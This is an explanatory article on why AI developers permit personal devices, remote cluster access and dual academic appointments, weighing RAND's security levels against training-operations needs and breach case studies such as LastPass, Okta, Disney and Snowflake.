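# Personal devices, remote cluster access and dual academic appointments as security exceptions for AI researchers

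## What rules do these exceptions depart from?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold files that rivals, criminals and foreign intelligence services have reason to steal. Like most technology companies, they protect those files with rules about which computers staff may use, how they connect and which accounts they log in with. A security exception is a departure from such a rule that the company either approves in writing or merely tolerates. AI researchers often want exceptions so they can work on a personal laptop or phone, reach the company's computing cluster from home or while traveling, and keep a university post alongside the company job.

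### The ordinary rule

Normally, each employee works under one employer identity, on a managed device and over a controlled network. Developers publish little about their own staff rules, so this description is based on a report by RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes what a developer would need at five security levels, SL1 to SL5. At SL1 and SL2, which are close to ordinary good corporate practice, the company assigns each employee a device and an account for that person's exclusive use. Everyone signs in through a central login system and keeps sensitive information on company devices, networks and cloud machines. Staff reach the most sensitive systems from the internal network or, when they are elsewhere, through an encrypted connection into it.

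A laptop or phone used for work is an endpoint, and it is a managed device if the employer controls its settings, updates and monitoring. Bring your own device (BYOD) means working on an endpoint the employee owns. This removes the employer's control, though sometimes only in part, because an employee can let the company install management software on a personal phone.

With remote cluster access, the company still runs the cluster, but researchers reach it over networks the company doesn't control, such as home or hotel Wi-Fi. On paper this is the mildest of the departures, since RAND accepts remote access at SL2 as long as the connection is encrypted and nobody uses unprotected Wi-Fi.

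A researcher with a dual appointment, employed by both an AI company and a university, no longer has a single employer identity. The researcher has a second account, and often a second machine, that university staff administer. The exceptions can also combine. A professor who works two days a week at a developer and logs in from home on her own laptop departs from every part of the ordinary rule.

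### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, which RAND put at a reported $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A thief would still have to pay the much smaller cost of running the model and know something about its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

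The weights of a leading model also take up terabytes, and a company can keep every copy on servers. Their size makes an egress limit useful, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. One of RAND's examples is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need more than eighty years to copy out a one-terabyte model. RAND still advises a wide safety margin, because a compressed copy, or perhaps a quarter of the weights, might be enough for a thief.

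No such cap protects algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the report on weights, illustrates their value: between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, while others fit in a few sentences. Experts at the authors' workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights are spread across code on researchers' hard drives, design documents, messages and people's memories, and the authors doubt that any company could gather them all in one guarded place.

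A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights. A thief can't run it, and it is of little use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a thief who has those can apply it to every later model, and one who doesn't can sell it.

Credentials (passwords, login records, key files) have hardly any value of their own, but they lead to both of the other assets. The same stolen login may open the team's documents and the cluster's storage. Credentials are also the easiest asset to go after. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials or trick staff into granting access, since both attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

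A researcher's laptop will hold insights and credentials, but probably no model weights. The danger to the weights is that an attacker could use the credentials to reach them.

### From login to training job

Picture a researcher who keeps every rule. Companies differ in the details, and her day is an illustration, not any one developer's procedure.

A researcher's company-issued laptop carries two kinds of security software. Mobile device management (MDM) enforces encryption, updates and screen locks, and lets the company wipe the laptop remotely if it is lost. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) watches for signs of compromise and can isolate the laptop from other systems. The company can rely on the laptop because it chose what runs there.

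She signs in with a password and a hardware key, a small plug-in device that she has to touch. The company is now relying on the account. The login server gives her browser a session token, a record that keeps her logged in so she doesn't have to sign in again for every page. Someone who copies the token may not need the password or the hardware key. Criminals use malware called infostealers to collect tokens, saved passwords and keys from infected machines.

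Repeated authentication and device attestation can make a stolen token less useful. At SL2, RAND suggests that staff authenticate again before a sensitive action if more than about a minute has passed since they last did so. Device attestation goes further by proving cryptographically to the server that the request comes from a known device in an approved state. If the server checks that proof at every request, a token copied to the thief's own computer should fail.

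In the office, her laptop is on the internal network. At home, she uses a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection from an outside device into the company's network. The VPN keeps the owner of the Wi-Fi from reading her traffic, but it doesn't stop malware already on the laptop from using the same connection. RAND also includes "zero trust" from SL1 upwards, an approach in which the company checks each request instead of trusting a machine because it is inside the network. The more fully a company adopts this approach, the less it relies on the network and the more it relies on the device and the account.

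To train a model, the researcher needs the cluster, a large group of servers fitted with GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. She logs in by secure shell (SSH), the usual way to work on a remote server. SSH often identifies a user by a key file on the laptop, so anyone who copies the file and obtains any passphrase that locks it may be able to log in as her. On the cluster, she writes a short script that specifies the code, the data and the number of GPUs, and submits it to a scheduler, a program that starts the job when enough machines are free. The job runs with her permissions and periodically saves a copy of the model's weights to the cluster's storage. It doesn't use the laptop, so she can close it while the job runs.

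A few sensitive actions, such as changing the code that reads the weights, should require approval from a second person, a rule called two-party authorisation. This rule and the egress limit are the only protections described here that can still work after the researcher's device, connection and login have all failed.

In the afternoon she studies the results, writes up why one variant beat another and argues about it in the team chat. By evening the laptop holds a fair amount of information that a competitor would want.

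### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

The protection needed depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with the security level of the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes and added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5. The sums of money given for the attacker classes are budgets for a single operation.

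| No. | Attacker (OC) | Rough scale of the operation | Protection (SL for weights, ISL for insights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely stop most untargeted or moderate-effort professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access | Can likely stop syndicates and insiders |
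| 4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Can likely stop most such operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

RAND deliberately used weaker wording at the bottom of the table. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for the time being.

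The levels rest on expert judgement. For the weights report, RAND interviewed 32 people, eight of them senior security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND then placed each defensive measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters, and adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 experts in 2025 and listed 44 vectors. Most of the six new ones involve watching researchers or getting them to talk.

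The insight levels build on the weight levels and do not replace them. A company could reasonably aim for both SL4 and ISL2 if it thought its weights were the more likely target.

Class 3 mixes different kinds of attacker, which matters here. RAND excludes insiders from the threat that SL2 is meant to withstand, but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Servers can't easily distinguish a researcher from an outsider who has taken over the researcher's laptop or session. RAND likewise argues that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. A company that has prepared only for opportunists may therefore have little protection against one who happens to obtain a single login.

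RAND writes that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A separate group of engineers and security specialists is now trying to turn the top level, SL5, into a full standard. Their preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

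Developers who cite the levels may be borrowing only the general idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company as saying that it aligns with RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. A promise of "RAND SL2" in that sense doesn't establish whether a company restricts personal laptops.

### Permission, habit and evasion

A researcher at work on her own laptop may be doing any of three things, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

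A researcher may have a written exception. Someone with authority approved it, probably with conditions, and can withdraw it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept this kind of exception to their limits on screen capture and clipboard export, provided that the organisation authorises and monitors each one.

An exception may also be a tolerated habit that nobody approved or stopped. At RAND's SL1, the company simply trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company systems, so such habits can easily form. The same can happen with weights. RAND notes that researchers may copy weights to another internal server to use them, and that untracked copies can build up as a result.

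Evasion is different because the employee hides it from the company. For example, an engineer might secretly copy design documents to a private account, intending to take them to a competitor. Since nobody permitted it, evasion is not a security exception, and evidence about it is only indirectly relevant to whether developers should grant one.

Much of the available evidence concerns habits rather than written exceptions. A company can end a written exception with a memo, but to stop a habit it needs a technical barrier such as device attestation, which lets the server reject unknown laptops whatever their owners believe the policy to be. Most people blocked this way would mean no harm, and RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to the mistakes and poor security hygiene of such people.

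## Why do AI labs allow them?

Dual appointments are the only one of the three exceptions that companies have explained at length. Facebook and several universities have defended them in public for years. For remote access, engineers have published figures on how often training runs fail and how often someone has to intervene. The case for personal devices can only be inferred from how technology companies usually work. Competition for staff strengthens all three cases, because a senior researcher who finds the rules too burdensome can usually find another employer.

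### Personal phones and laptops

The personal device a researcher is most likely to use for work is a phone. Researchers use it for team chat and, with many login systems, to approve sign-ins by tapping a message. Allowing this gets the employer quicker replies. A company phone could do both jobs, and a hardware key can confirm a login without a phone, but letting researchers use their own phones saves some money and spares them the nuisance of carrying two.

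The reasons for allowing personal laptops are probably more varied. A start-up's first employees tend to work on whatever they already own, and the habit can persist after the company has something worth stealing. Contractors with several clients bring their own machines. Researchers have favourite editors and small programs they wrote years ago, and some will switch to a personal laptop if the IT department takes two weeks to approve a tool. A second laptop from the company would meet all of these needs if it arrived promptly and people could install what they need on it. These explanations are inferences from common industry practice, not any AI developer's account of its own policy.

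The closest thing to testimony from inside the labs comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, and his brother Edouard, its technology chief, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers during an inquiry they coordinated with the State Department. They told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff took their laptops to work at the nearest Starbucks, and that some people ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. One insider described a security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared.

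The brothers wouldn't say which lab did what, to protect their sources. Outsiders therefore can't check the account or tell whether it describes a few careless people or the whole industry. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper.

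The Starbucks story also leaves out who owned the laptops and how they connected. A managed laptop, properly connected, would meet RAND's SL2 conditions for remote access, but an employee's own laptop with research code on it would not. The newspaper's reporter remarked that remote work from a coffee shop is hardly unusual in American start-up culture. That may be the only reason staff worked there, in which case it was a tolerated habit and nobody weighed the reasons for it.

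### Training runs that fail at night

A training job may still need human attention even when it no longer needs the researcher's laptop. The GPUs that train a large model exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip can halt all of them. A person or program then has to remove the bad machine and restart the job from the last saved copy of the weights. If a job on 16,000 GPUs stops at midnight and nobody notices until eight in the morning, the company loses 128,000 GPU-hours.

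A few years ago much of this was manual work. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model, on 992 GPUs over about two months in 2021 and 2022. In *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (2022), Zhang, Roller and colleagues reported at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. A person had to step in for about a third of the restarts, or roughly every other day. The team also had to use judgement on other problems. When the training loss, a running measure of the model's errors, shot up, they lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier copy of the weights. Meta published a day-by-day logbook of such repairs with the model.

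By 2024 Meta was training on about sixteen times as many GPUs, and failures were much more frequent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected, or nearly eight a day. Only three interruptions, about one every eighteen days, required significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest. Engineers may also have made smaller repairs that the paper didn't count as significant.

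ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since described similar automation. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 percent of its time on productive training. That figure measures lost time, so it doesn't show how often engineers still have to get up at night. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also have quite different rates.

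These numbers support having someone who can reach the cluster at any hour, but not letting every researcher reach it from anywhere. A rota of a few on-call engineers with company laptops would cover the hardware failures. Those engineers would still need remote access overnight unless they worked a night shift in the office, which would cost little compared with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

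A rota suits everyday research less well. Someone who starts a dozen small experiments in the evening may want to look at them before bed, stop the ones that are going badly and launch others. A colleague on duty wouldn't know which to stop. The researcher could set rules that automatically end an experiment when its results pass some threshold, but this would recover only part of the lost time. Remote access probably makes this kind of work faster, though a company could decide to work a little more slowly.

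Distance is another reason labs allow these exceptions. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook, now Meta, was dealing with it by setting up AI labs near the universities where it recruited, for professors who didn't want to move to its headquarters in Menlo Park. "Basically you have to get the talent where it is," said Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist. Only a rich company can keep opening offices for this purpose, and remote access is close to a necessity for a researcher who lives far from any of them.

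### Facebook's case for the professor with two jobs

LeCun had two employers himself. He joined Facebook in 2013 and kept his professorship at New York University, where, as he told the NYU Center for Data Science, he meant to go on teaching and to keep his lab with its students and postdocs. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, made similar arrangements that year. It recruited seven Oxford academics, three of whom remained professors there, and Google gave their departments a seven-figure sum, according to Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*

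In July 2018 Facebook announced more appointments of this type and argued for them. Professors from Carnegie Mellon, Washington, Oxford and Berkeley were joining its AI research group and would keep their university positions, in most cases explicitly part-time. The company said this arrangement was common in the group and named seven other researchers, besides LeCun, who worked this way. It compared them to professors of medicine, law and business, many of whom also practise. Its researchers could continue teaching, advising students and publishing. Facebook also promised the universities millions in funding so that the professors would spend less time raising money for their labs.

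LeCun told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that professors with dual appointments usually gave the company 20, 50 or 80 percent of their time. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* reported that he gave Facebook 80 percent of his own time and that the company had hired a dozen or more AI researchers into dual roles.

Facebook was part of a wider shift. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Morrisett, Patel and colleagues, 2019) drew on six months of interviews with senior people in universities, industry and government. The usual arrangement had been a day a week of consulting, plus the summer, but interviewees now described even splits, or four days at the company and one at the university, often with no end date. The report has no counts and concentrates on self-driving cars, so it is good evidence that the pattern existed but weak evidence of how common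 it was.

Professors wanted dual appointments largely for the computing power. Morrisett and colleagues noted that renting the GPUs for a single training run of a model like BERT, Google's 2018 language model, cost tens of thousands of dollars. Few academics could afford this without a company behind them. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who joined DeepMind, told Matthews that he wanted to do research full time, with "fabulous resources" and without other academic duties. The company gained a senior scientist and an early look at that scientist's students.

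A dual appointment lets a university keep someone it might otherwise lose. "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero," said Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington, in UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). UIDP is a membership body that promotes such collaboration, and its report favors these appointments. Washington's computer science school obtained a formal "policy exception" to the university's rules on leave. After two years under the ordinary rules, a professor can apply to spend up to a third of their time at a company indefinitely, or up to half for four years, subject to annual review. The school worries more about divided commitment than about intellectual property.

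### What Yue measured

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) used publication records to examine whether professors do better work with a company's backing. Daniel Yue, then at Harvard Business School, searched for pre-2017 papers by authors from leading AI conferences and found 3,965 researchers who had listed both a company and a university on the same paper. Most were senior, and most listed both affiliations in only a single year.

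At the top conferences, papers with corporate involvement averaged 115 citations after five years, compared with 38 for papers without it. But companies hire people whose work was already widely cited, so Yue compared papers by the same researcher in the same year, some written with company colleagues and some with university colleagues. Most of the gap disappeared after she also adjusted for the university and the co-authors' experience. Papers written with company colleagues still received between 12 and 44 percent more citations, adjusted for the norms of each field, depending on the statistical model.

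Yue explains the gain as a trade-off. A company supplies data, engineers and computing power, but it also steers researchers towards problems it cares about. If its resources are large enough, the work benefits overall. His results fit this account. Corporate involvement made a paper 54 percent more likely to rank among the most cited, and the effect was greater at companies that published more research. Topics also shifted towards areas such as language processing and away from medicine, biochemistry and physics.

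Researchers aren't assigned to projects at random, so a professor may take the more promising ideas to the company. The papers also date from a time when the leading companies published freely. An AI lab that now keeps its best techniques secret may get just as much from a professor without publishing anything for others to cite.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is weak evidence for the dual appointment itself. Yue measured what a professor's papers gain from the company, and a professor who left the university to join full time would get the same computers and colleagues. He argues that companies allow the second post because senior AI researchers were scarce enough to insist on keeping their students and their freedom to direct their own research. He quotes a profile of Joelle Pineau, who split her time equally between leading research at Facebook and working at McGill University.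 She had given up teaching entirely, and her McGill projects received money from Google, Samsung and Huawei, which suggests that a professor's second job can involve several outside interests.

### "You Cannot Serve Two Masters"

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two fellow professors, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, criticised dual affiliation in a 2018 blog post titled "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios's summary, they argued that it harms students and hobbles research and innovation.

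Morrisett and colleagues described how such harm could come about. A professor who is on campus one day a week has less time to supervise students, recruit staff and help run the department. Students may drift towards the company's problems to get the professor's attention, and the authors had heard of students quietly complaining about this. The professor has great power over a student's career and now also has a financial interest in where the student's work leads. Morrisett and colleagues thought the arrangement could also help students by giving them harder problems and better equipment, and they asked for safeguards rather than a ban.

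LeCun had already answered the charge that Facebook was draining universities. He told GeekWire that the company took only one or two people from each, and that "we don't hire five people from the same university". GeekWire also reported one critic's accusation that a major corporation had gone after a department's entire language-processing faculty. Jitendra Malik, who spent most of his time at Facebook while still advising students at Berkeley, told Axios that he had paid his dues to academia. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, proposed that researchers split their time evenly between company and university, rather than giving the company 80 percent. The critics Axios interviewed preferred that companies pay for more academic research.

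Some institutions refused joint appointments. Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, told Matthews that the society had none because it wanted to set its own rules.

The dispute was about what universities lose, and hardly anyone in it mentioned what a company might lose. LeCun even presented the flow of information between the two as an advantage of dual appointments. He told GeekWire that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP", so that the boundary between company and university would not be "too impermeable". That argument made sense for a research group that published its findings, but it is a poor one for a lab that guards its algorithmic insights. Much of the public case for dual appointments dates from before AI labs became so secretive.

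### How common are dual appointments now?

Nobody seems to have counted dual appointments across the leading labs. The best figure for a single institution comes from Washington's computer science school, where 19 of 75 tenure-track faculty held joint jobs with companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA in January 2024. A quarter of the faculty is a large share, but the school is close to technology companies and has a policy written for these appointments. UIDP also doesn't separate AI researchers from other faculty.

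Some professors interviewed for *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) saw no change in how often companies and universities agree on dual appointments. Anasse Bari of New York University thought these appointments had become less common, because companies were offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

Some senior researchers still hold dual appointments. In 2024 Harvard created a part-time chair, the Catalyst Professorship, for senior faculty who also work in industry. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026), two of its first three holders work for AI developers. Boaz Barak works on safety and alignment on OpenAI's technical staff, and Michael Brenner is a principal scientist at Google Research. Both took up the chair in autumn 2025. LeCun left Meta that year, and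 Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* now lists him as executive chairman of a new company, AMI Labs, and still as a professor at New York University.

Many of the professors who have recently joined AI companies, however, are on leave from their universities. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, names several, including the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek at Anthropic and Alexander Imas at Google. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who is also on leave, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. A professor on leave works only for the company, although their university account may well stay open.

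Academics who take leave to work at an AI lab may also end up resigning from their university. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that Ben Levinstein, a philosopher who had been on leave at Anthropic, is giving up his post at the University of Illinois this autumn. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the technology news site The Information that he expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay in industry, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up industry's computing resources and return to research with poorly equipped graduate students.

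Leave therefore gives a company most of what it wants from a professor, and gives the professor the computing power, without two active jobs. Consulting one day a week is a smaller commitment, though Morrisett and colleagues found that some professors who do this still sign employee contracts. Neither arrangement suits someone who wants to spend most of the week at a lab and still teach every year. Barak values his two posts partly because he can use what he learns in industry to teach AI safety to Harvard students. That requires a second employer and, in practice, a university account, but not the use of one laptop for both jobs.

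## What can an attacker reach through a researcher's personal device?

An attacker who takes over a researcher's personal laptop or phone can reach whatever the researcher can open from it. At an AI developer, that might include team chat, design documents and code, plus any passwords or key files that give access to other systems. The best-documented break-ins through personal devices and accounts happened at other kinds of companies, so the risk to AI developers has to be inferred from them.

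### What the employer gives up

When a flaw is found in a browser or operating system, a company can push the fix to every managed laptop and cut off those that don't install it. It can only ask an employee to update a home computer. It also can't control what else is on that computer, which might include games, a film library or software downloaded by a family member.

EDR is usually missing too. An employee may reasonably object to software that lets the employer watch a machine the whole family uses, but without EDR the company gets no warning when malware starts collecting passwords. If the laptop goes missing, the company can't wipe it remotely. If malware turns up on it, investigators need the owner's permission to examine it, and the laptop may never have kept the records they need.

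Some employers let staff work on personal devices only through a web browser, reasoning that no company files then need to stay on the laptop. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in 2021 that employers who do this can't reliably enforce any technical control against data loss. An attacker who has compromised the laptop can read each page the browser displays and copy saved passwords and session tokens. The Centre advised these employers to make sure their staff understand the risks, but this won't help much against malware that staff can't see.

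The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, relied on that guidance when it fined the password company LastPass. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) is an unusually detailed public account of a break-in through an employee's home computer.

### An engineer's home computer

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault that opens with one master password. Its own staff used it for work. In 2022 they needed a company laptop, a VPN and a second login factor to join the company's internal network from outside, and they had to enrol their phones in management software to receive company email on them. But they could open their work password vaults over the internet from any computer, and the vaults of four senior engineers held a key that helped to unlock the backups of the customer database.

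One of the four ran Plex, a program for streaming films and music, on his home desktop computer. On 12 August 2022 an attacker used a known flaw in Plex to take control of the computer and install a keylogger, malware that records what someone types. LastPass later confirmed to a journalist that the engineer was running an old version of Plex without the fix (*LastPass breach update*, 2023).

The keylogger captured the engineer's master password. LastPass also required a second factor, but the attacker bypassed it by copying a cookie, a small file that marked the computer as a trusted device. The engineer had linked his work vault to his personal one, as LastPass encouraged staff to do, so the same password opened both. In the work vault, the attacker found the decryption key and an access key for the company's cloud storage.

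The attacker needed one more key. Someone had already stolen an encrypted copy of it by compromising a software developer's company-issued laptop and copying 14 of about 200 code repositories. The key from the engineer's vault decrypted that copy. In a post dated March 1, 2023, Toubba (2023), then LastPass's chief executive, told customers that information from the first theft had helped to identify targets for the second. The ICO said different attackers might have carried out the two thefts.

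With all three keys, the attacker could download the backups, which contained the email addresses of 1.6 million customers in the UK alone, along with many names and phone numbers. The backups also contained the customers' vaults, which were still encrypted except for the website addresses.

LastPass had noticed the first break-in and replaced its cloud access keys between 16 and 18 August. On 20 August, the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault without the company's knowledge. LastPass had assumed that its encrypted storage key was safe because only four vaults held the means of decrypting it, but it could not see activity on the home computer through which the attacker had reached one of them.

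The ICO faulted LastPass for letting senior staff open work vaults on unmanaged devices and link their work and personal accounts. It held the company responsible even though the flaw was in Plex, and fined it £1.2 million. Separate passwords wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack, but the attacker would have had to wait, undetected, until the engineer opened his work vault directly. Working on personal devices had been a general practice at LastPass. The company has since given every employee company devices and allows work on personal ones only as a written exception with explicit approval.

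An AI developer could easily have the same gap. It might require a VPN and a company laptop to reach the training cluster, yet let researchers open the password manager from any browser. If the password manager holds a key to the cluster's storage, an attacker could get to that storage through the browser on a researcher's personal device.

### Work passwords that follow people home

A company's passwords can also be exposed through a home computer that nobody chose to use for work. Browsers such as Chrome offer to save passwords and, if the user signs in to the browser with a personal Google account, can copy them to that person's other devices. A researcher who does this on her company laptop may copy a work password to an old desktop at home. Her employer has no chance to approve or refuse the desktop, because she never meant to work on it.

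Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, traced a 2023 breach to an employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile on an Okta-managed laptop and saved the username and password of a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, wrote that these credentials most likely leaked through a compromise of the employee's Google account or personal device. Okta didn't prove that either was the source.

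With the service account password from an employee's browser, the attacker could get into Okta's customer support system. From 28 September to 17 October, the attacker had access to files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser traffic that customers had sent in when asking for help, and these contained session tokens. The attacker used the tokens to take over the sessions of five customers.

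Okta was slow to detect the intrusion. One customer, the password company 1Password, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta searched its logs for people opening support cases, but the attacker was going straight to a list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. A second customer supplied a suspicious IP address on 13 October, and Okta disabled the account four days later.

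Okta then blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. It also changed its product so that Okta administrators must log in again when their network location changes, which makes a copied session token harder to use. Okta (2025) has since recommended separate, company-managed browser profiles for work, arguing that a personal profile can bypass company controls and leaves no reliable audit trail. Okta promotes its own product as part of this solution, but its 2023 breach does illustrate the problem.

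### A fake AI tool at Disney

The 2024 Disney theft fits AI researchers' habits more closely, because it began with a free AI tool. Ryan Kramer posted a program on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on other platforms. He presented it as an AI art generator, but it also gave him access to the computer of anyone who installed it. 404 Media's *Man who hacked Disney with malicious AI tool pleads guilty* identified the program as an extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and reported that he had specifically targeted AI users.

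A Disney employee downloaded the program onto a personal computer in April or May. Kramer got into an online account where the employee stored personal and work passwords, and from there into Disney's team chat on Slack. In May he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels. He later threatened the employee while posing as a Russian hacktivist group, and published the files in July when he got no reply. This account comes from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer* (2025), which drew on Kramer's admissions in a plea agreement.

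Device attestation on Slack would probably have stopped the attacker, since neither his computer nor the employee's was managed by Disney. A tight limit on outbound data would have prevented the bulk download.

An AI developer could apply such a limit to its chat, but a thief who can search the channels may need only a few messages. Researchers also try out new tools as part of their work, often from GitHub and before anyone has checked them. Banning this at work might lead them to do it at home, where EDR is less likely to catch any malware.

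### The trade in stolen logins

LastPass's attacker chose an engineer with valuable access. Most criminals who use infostealers instead infect whatever computers they can and look through the stolen passwords later. A criminal who has never heard of a researcher's employer can therefore steal the researcher's work login and sell it to someone who recognizes the employer.

The thefts from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, began with old logins of this kind. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, told Computer Weekly that a group had used stolen credentials to get into the accounts of more than 100 customers since at least April 2024. The group copied their data and demanded money. In every case that customers hired it to investigate, Mandiant found that exposed credentials were the root cause.

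Some of the passwords used in the Snowflake attacks had been stolen as early as November 2020 and still worked. TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* reports that credentials for at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the attackers used had been exposed before. The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims* quotes Mandiant's finding that infostealers had first infected contractors' computers, which the contractors also used for gaming and pirated software. Such a computer may hold logins for several clients. Carmakal thought the stolen credentials had often come from personal computers, but the exact share is unknown.

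Personal use of these machines was only part of the failure. SecurityWeek reported that the compromised accounts had no second login factor, still used the exposed passwords, and accepted connections from any network. A second factor would have made a password from 2020 much less useful, regardless of who owned the computer it came from.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Software flaws were the starting point for 31 percent of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Credentials still matter after the attacker gets in. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* reports that attackers abused them at some stage in 39 percent of breaches.

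Verizon examined victims of ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. It found that 73 percent of them had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack. For half of that group, the infection or leak came within 95 days of the attack.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because credential leaks are common. Small organisations in the data had a median of seven a year and larger ones had 20, so finding one in the year before an attack isn't surprising. The 73 percent figure also combines infections with other leaks and doesn't separate personal computers from company ones, so it can't show how often corporate logins leak through unmanaged devices.

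Verizon's sample of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches is large but not random, because it combines Verizon's own cases with those contributed by police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and others. It is useful for learning what breaches have in common, but it can't give the chance that a particular personal laptop, let alone an AI researcher's, will pick up an infostealer this year.

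SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for stolen logins, reports recovering data from 13.2 million infostealer infections in 2025, with an average of 50 credentials from each. Of those infections, 40 percent were on devices with EDR or antivirus software. This suggests that security software misses many infections, but it doesn't show how well company device management works, because many home computers run antivirus too.

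SpyCloud also reports that criminal brokers charge about $700 for access through an ordinary account and about $1,300 for access through an administrator's. The lower price is within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur's entire operation. A login at a leading AI developer would presumably cost more if the broker recognised what it was. Even so, an attacker with little skill may be able to buy initial access that would otherwise take a capable professional weeks to gain.

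### Two infected devices at OpenAI

Company control doesn't make a device safe. On 11 May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP put malware into TanStack, a collection of free code that web developers build into their own programs. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that the group published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages. This is called a supply-chain attack because the victim installs the malware along with software it trusts.

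Malware infected two employee devices in OpenAI's corporate environment. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers then stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories the two employees could open. The repositories also contained signing certificates, which let a computer check that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI decided to replace the certificates, so everyone using its Mac apps had to install an update.

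OpenAI, working with an outside forensic firm, found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials or reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. This is the company's own early account, published two days after the attack on TanStack.

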